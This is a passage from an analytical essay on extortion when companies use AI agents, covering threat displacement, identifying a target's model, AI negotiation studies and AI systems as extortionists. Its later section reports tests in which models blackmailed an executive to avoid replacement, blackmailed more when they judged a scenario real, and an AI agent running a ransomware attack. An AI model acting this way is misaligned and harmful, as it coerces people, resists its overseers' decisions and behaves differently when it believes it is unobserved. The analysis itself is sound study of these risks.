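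Older agents are another weak point. A company may deliberately keep its treasury agent on a version it has tested, because a new one might handle invoices differently. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) warns that AI agents can try every known software flaw at almost no cost, which makes neglected systems more exposed. Extortionists could similarly keep a collection of threats that worked on old models and send them to any company that might still run one.

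Many people will face extortionists without an AI agent to respond for them. An update that makes AI agents resist threats won't protect a shopkeeper who pays bills by hand. Assistants that screen messages might protect some people, but an extortionist could still phone those people directly. As more companies learn to resist threats, individuals may make up a growing share of the targets who can still be made to pay.

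### Can an extortionist recognise the model?

An extortionist can often buy access to the same AI model as a target and try a thousand threats on it in private, whereas a thief can't privately check a stranger's car for a tracker. If the target's supplier is public knowledge, or its agent reveals which model it uses, the target's resistance to extortion may be almost as easy to see as the protection on the Ford models with LoJack in Mexico. Extortionists could then look for companies that use a different model.

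Private tests on a model bought from the developer won't show what instructions the target company has given its agent or whether the agent has authority to pay. The model may also behave differently when the threat is real. When Anthropic told Claude to judge whether a simulated situation was real before acting, Claude resorted to blackmail more often if it had concluded that the situation was real. A model's response to being blackmailed could depend on the same judgement, though the experiment didn't test this.

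Identifying a model remotely can also be difficult. Baciu's investigators had records of the attacker's commands, which showed signs of AI but didn't identify the model. An extortionist who can talk to the target's agent should learn more, because the agent's wording and mistakes may show which model it uses.

Companies might not know which model they have. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. A company that bought its treasury agent from such a reseller might advertise that the agent resists extortion when it doesn't. Extortionists who believed the advertisement would stay away at first, but one successful test could expose the company as an easy target.

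Agents would be hardest to tell apart if companies used the same model and kept their payment rules secret. A shared service could receive threats for all of them and send every extortionist the same brief reply. An extortionist could then learn nothing about a particular company by testing the model privately, and would have to make a real threat and wait to see whether the company paid.

This arrangement would last only if the companies that pay also kept quiet. An extortionist who receives money knows that the company pays, and can sell its name to others. The companies that pay would therefore be identified one at a time and exposed to repeated demands, while the rest would be better protected.

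### Stronger and weaker negotiators

An extortionist's AI may also be a better negotiator than the target. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The models divided up items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Capability gaps were less disruptive in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it.

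*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains and found that which company made a model strongly affected how agents divided the gains, sometimes more than the model's capability did. Results also depended on the opponent, so a model that bargained well against copies of itself might do badly against another company's model. An extortionist could therefore do better by testing particular pairs of models than by buying the most capable one.

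Inconsistent negotiating also limits how well models exploit others. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not use this consistently as the negotiation went on. An AI extortionist might correctly infer that a finance director fears publicity most and still make a poor series of demands.

These were ordinary negotiations, in which both sides could gain from a deal. A stronger opponent gains little by arguing with a treasury agent that can't pay under threat. The opponent's advantage matters more against people and agents who can still decide to pay.

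Better negotiators could therefore make displacement more harmful without making it more common. Suppose the displaced share is 0.3 and each displaced threat does 2.4 times as much harm as the one it replaces. Protection does more good than harm, because displaced threats do only 0.72 (0.3 × 2.4) times as much harm as protection prevents. If extortionists adopt AI negotiators that raise the harm to the new targets by half, the ratio of 2.4 rises to 3.6 and the product to 1.08, so protection does slightly more harm than good. This assumes the negotiators wouldn't also have done more harm to the protected companies had those companies been unprotected. If the negotiators would have raised the harm to both groups by half, the ratio would stay at 2.4.

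The effect on ransom demands may be small. The estimates in Murray and colleagues' study rest partly on the reasoning that the size of a ransom depends more on what the victim can afford than on the attacker's skill. A better negotiator can't extract $1 million from a firm that has $50,000, but may be more likely to get the $50,000.

### AI systems as extortionists

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of whether 16 AI models would blackmail people to achieve the models' own goals. Each model managed a fictional company's email and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. It read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%.

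These rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic designed the situation so that blackmail seemed the model's only way to protect its goal. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use at the time.

In the 2026 tests described earlier, most of the first models in Compassion in Machine Learning's benchmark made threats unprompted, while the two Claude models in Smith and colleagues' tests rarely made threats even when told to use coercion. The situations differed between the tests, so the results don't show whether AI systems have become more or less inclined to blackmail.

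A model about to be replaced is hard to deter from extortion. Sending an email about an affair takes almost no effort, and if the executive refuses, the model is no worse off than if it had made no threat. A reputation for refusal helps only if the model has information about it and some reason not to try anyway. The company could stop the executive from being able to cancel the replacement alone, but a model trying to avoid replacement might then threaten whoever could still cancel it.

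A developer can reduce this danger by training its models not to blackmail. That would protect executives, finance directors and other AI agents equally, so it wouldn't lead a model to switch targets. But it wouldn't stop criminals from using a different model.

AI systems already carry out extortion for criminals. Clark describes a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig considers the first documented case run from start to finish by an AI agent. After one failed login, the agent found a working solution in 31 seconds. A person presumably started the agent. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) cautions against treating the case as a catastrophe.

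The agent was much better at causing damage than at extortion. It encrypted the victim's data but never saved the key, so paying the ransom could not have restored anything. The payment address may also have been a mistake, because it matches an example used throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. Clark could not tell whether the agent had copied it from memory or the criminals controlled it.

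Refusal may do little to deter such an extortionist. If an agent is as unaware of payment as Samin's stone with "Threat" written on it, it will keep attacking no matter what its targets do. Its operator might give up if no money arrived, but Clark points out that an agent using stolen access to AI models costs almost nothing to run. The operator could leave it running for months on the chance that someone would pay.
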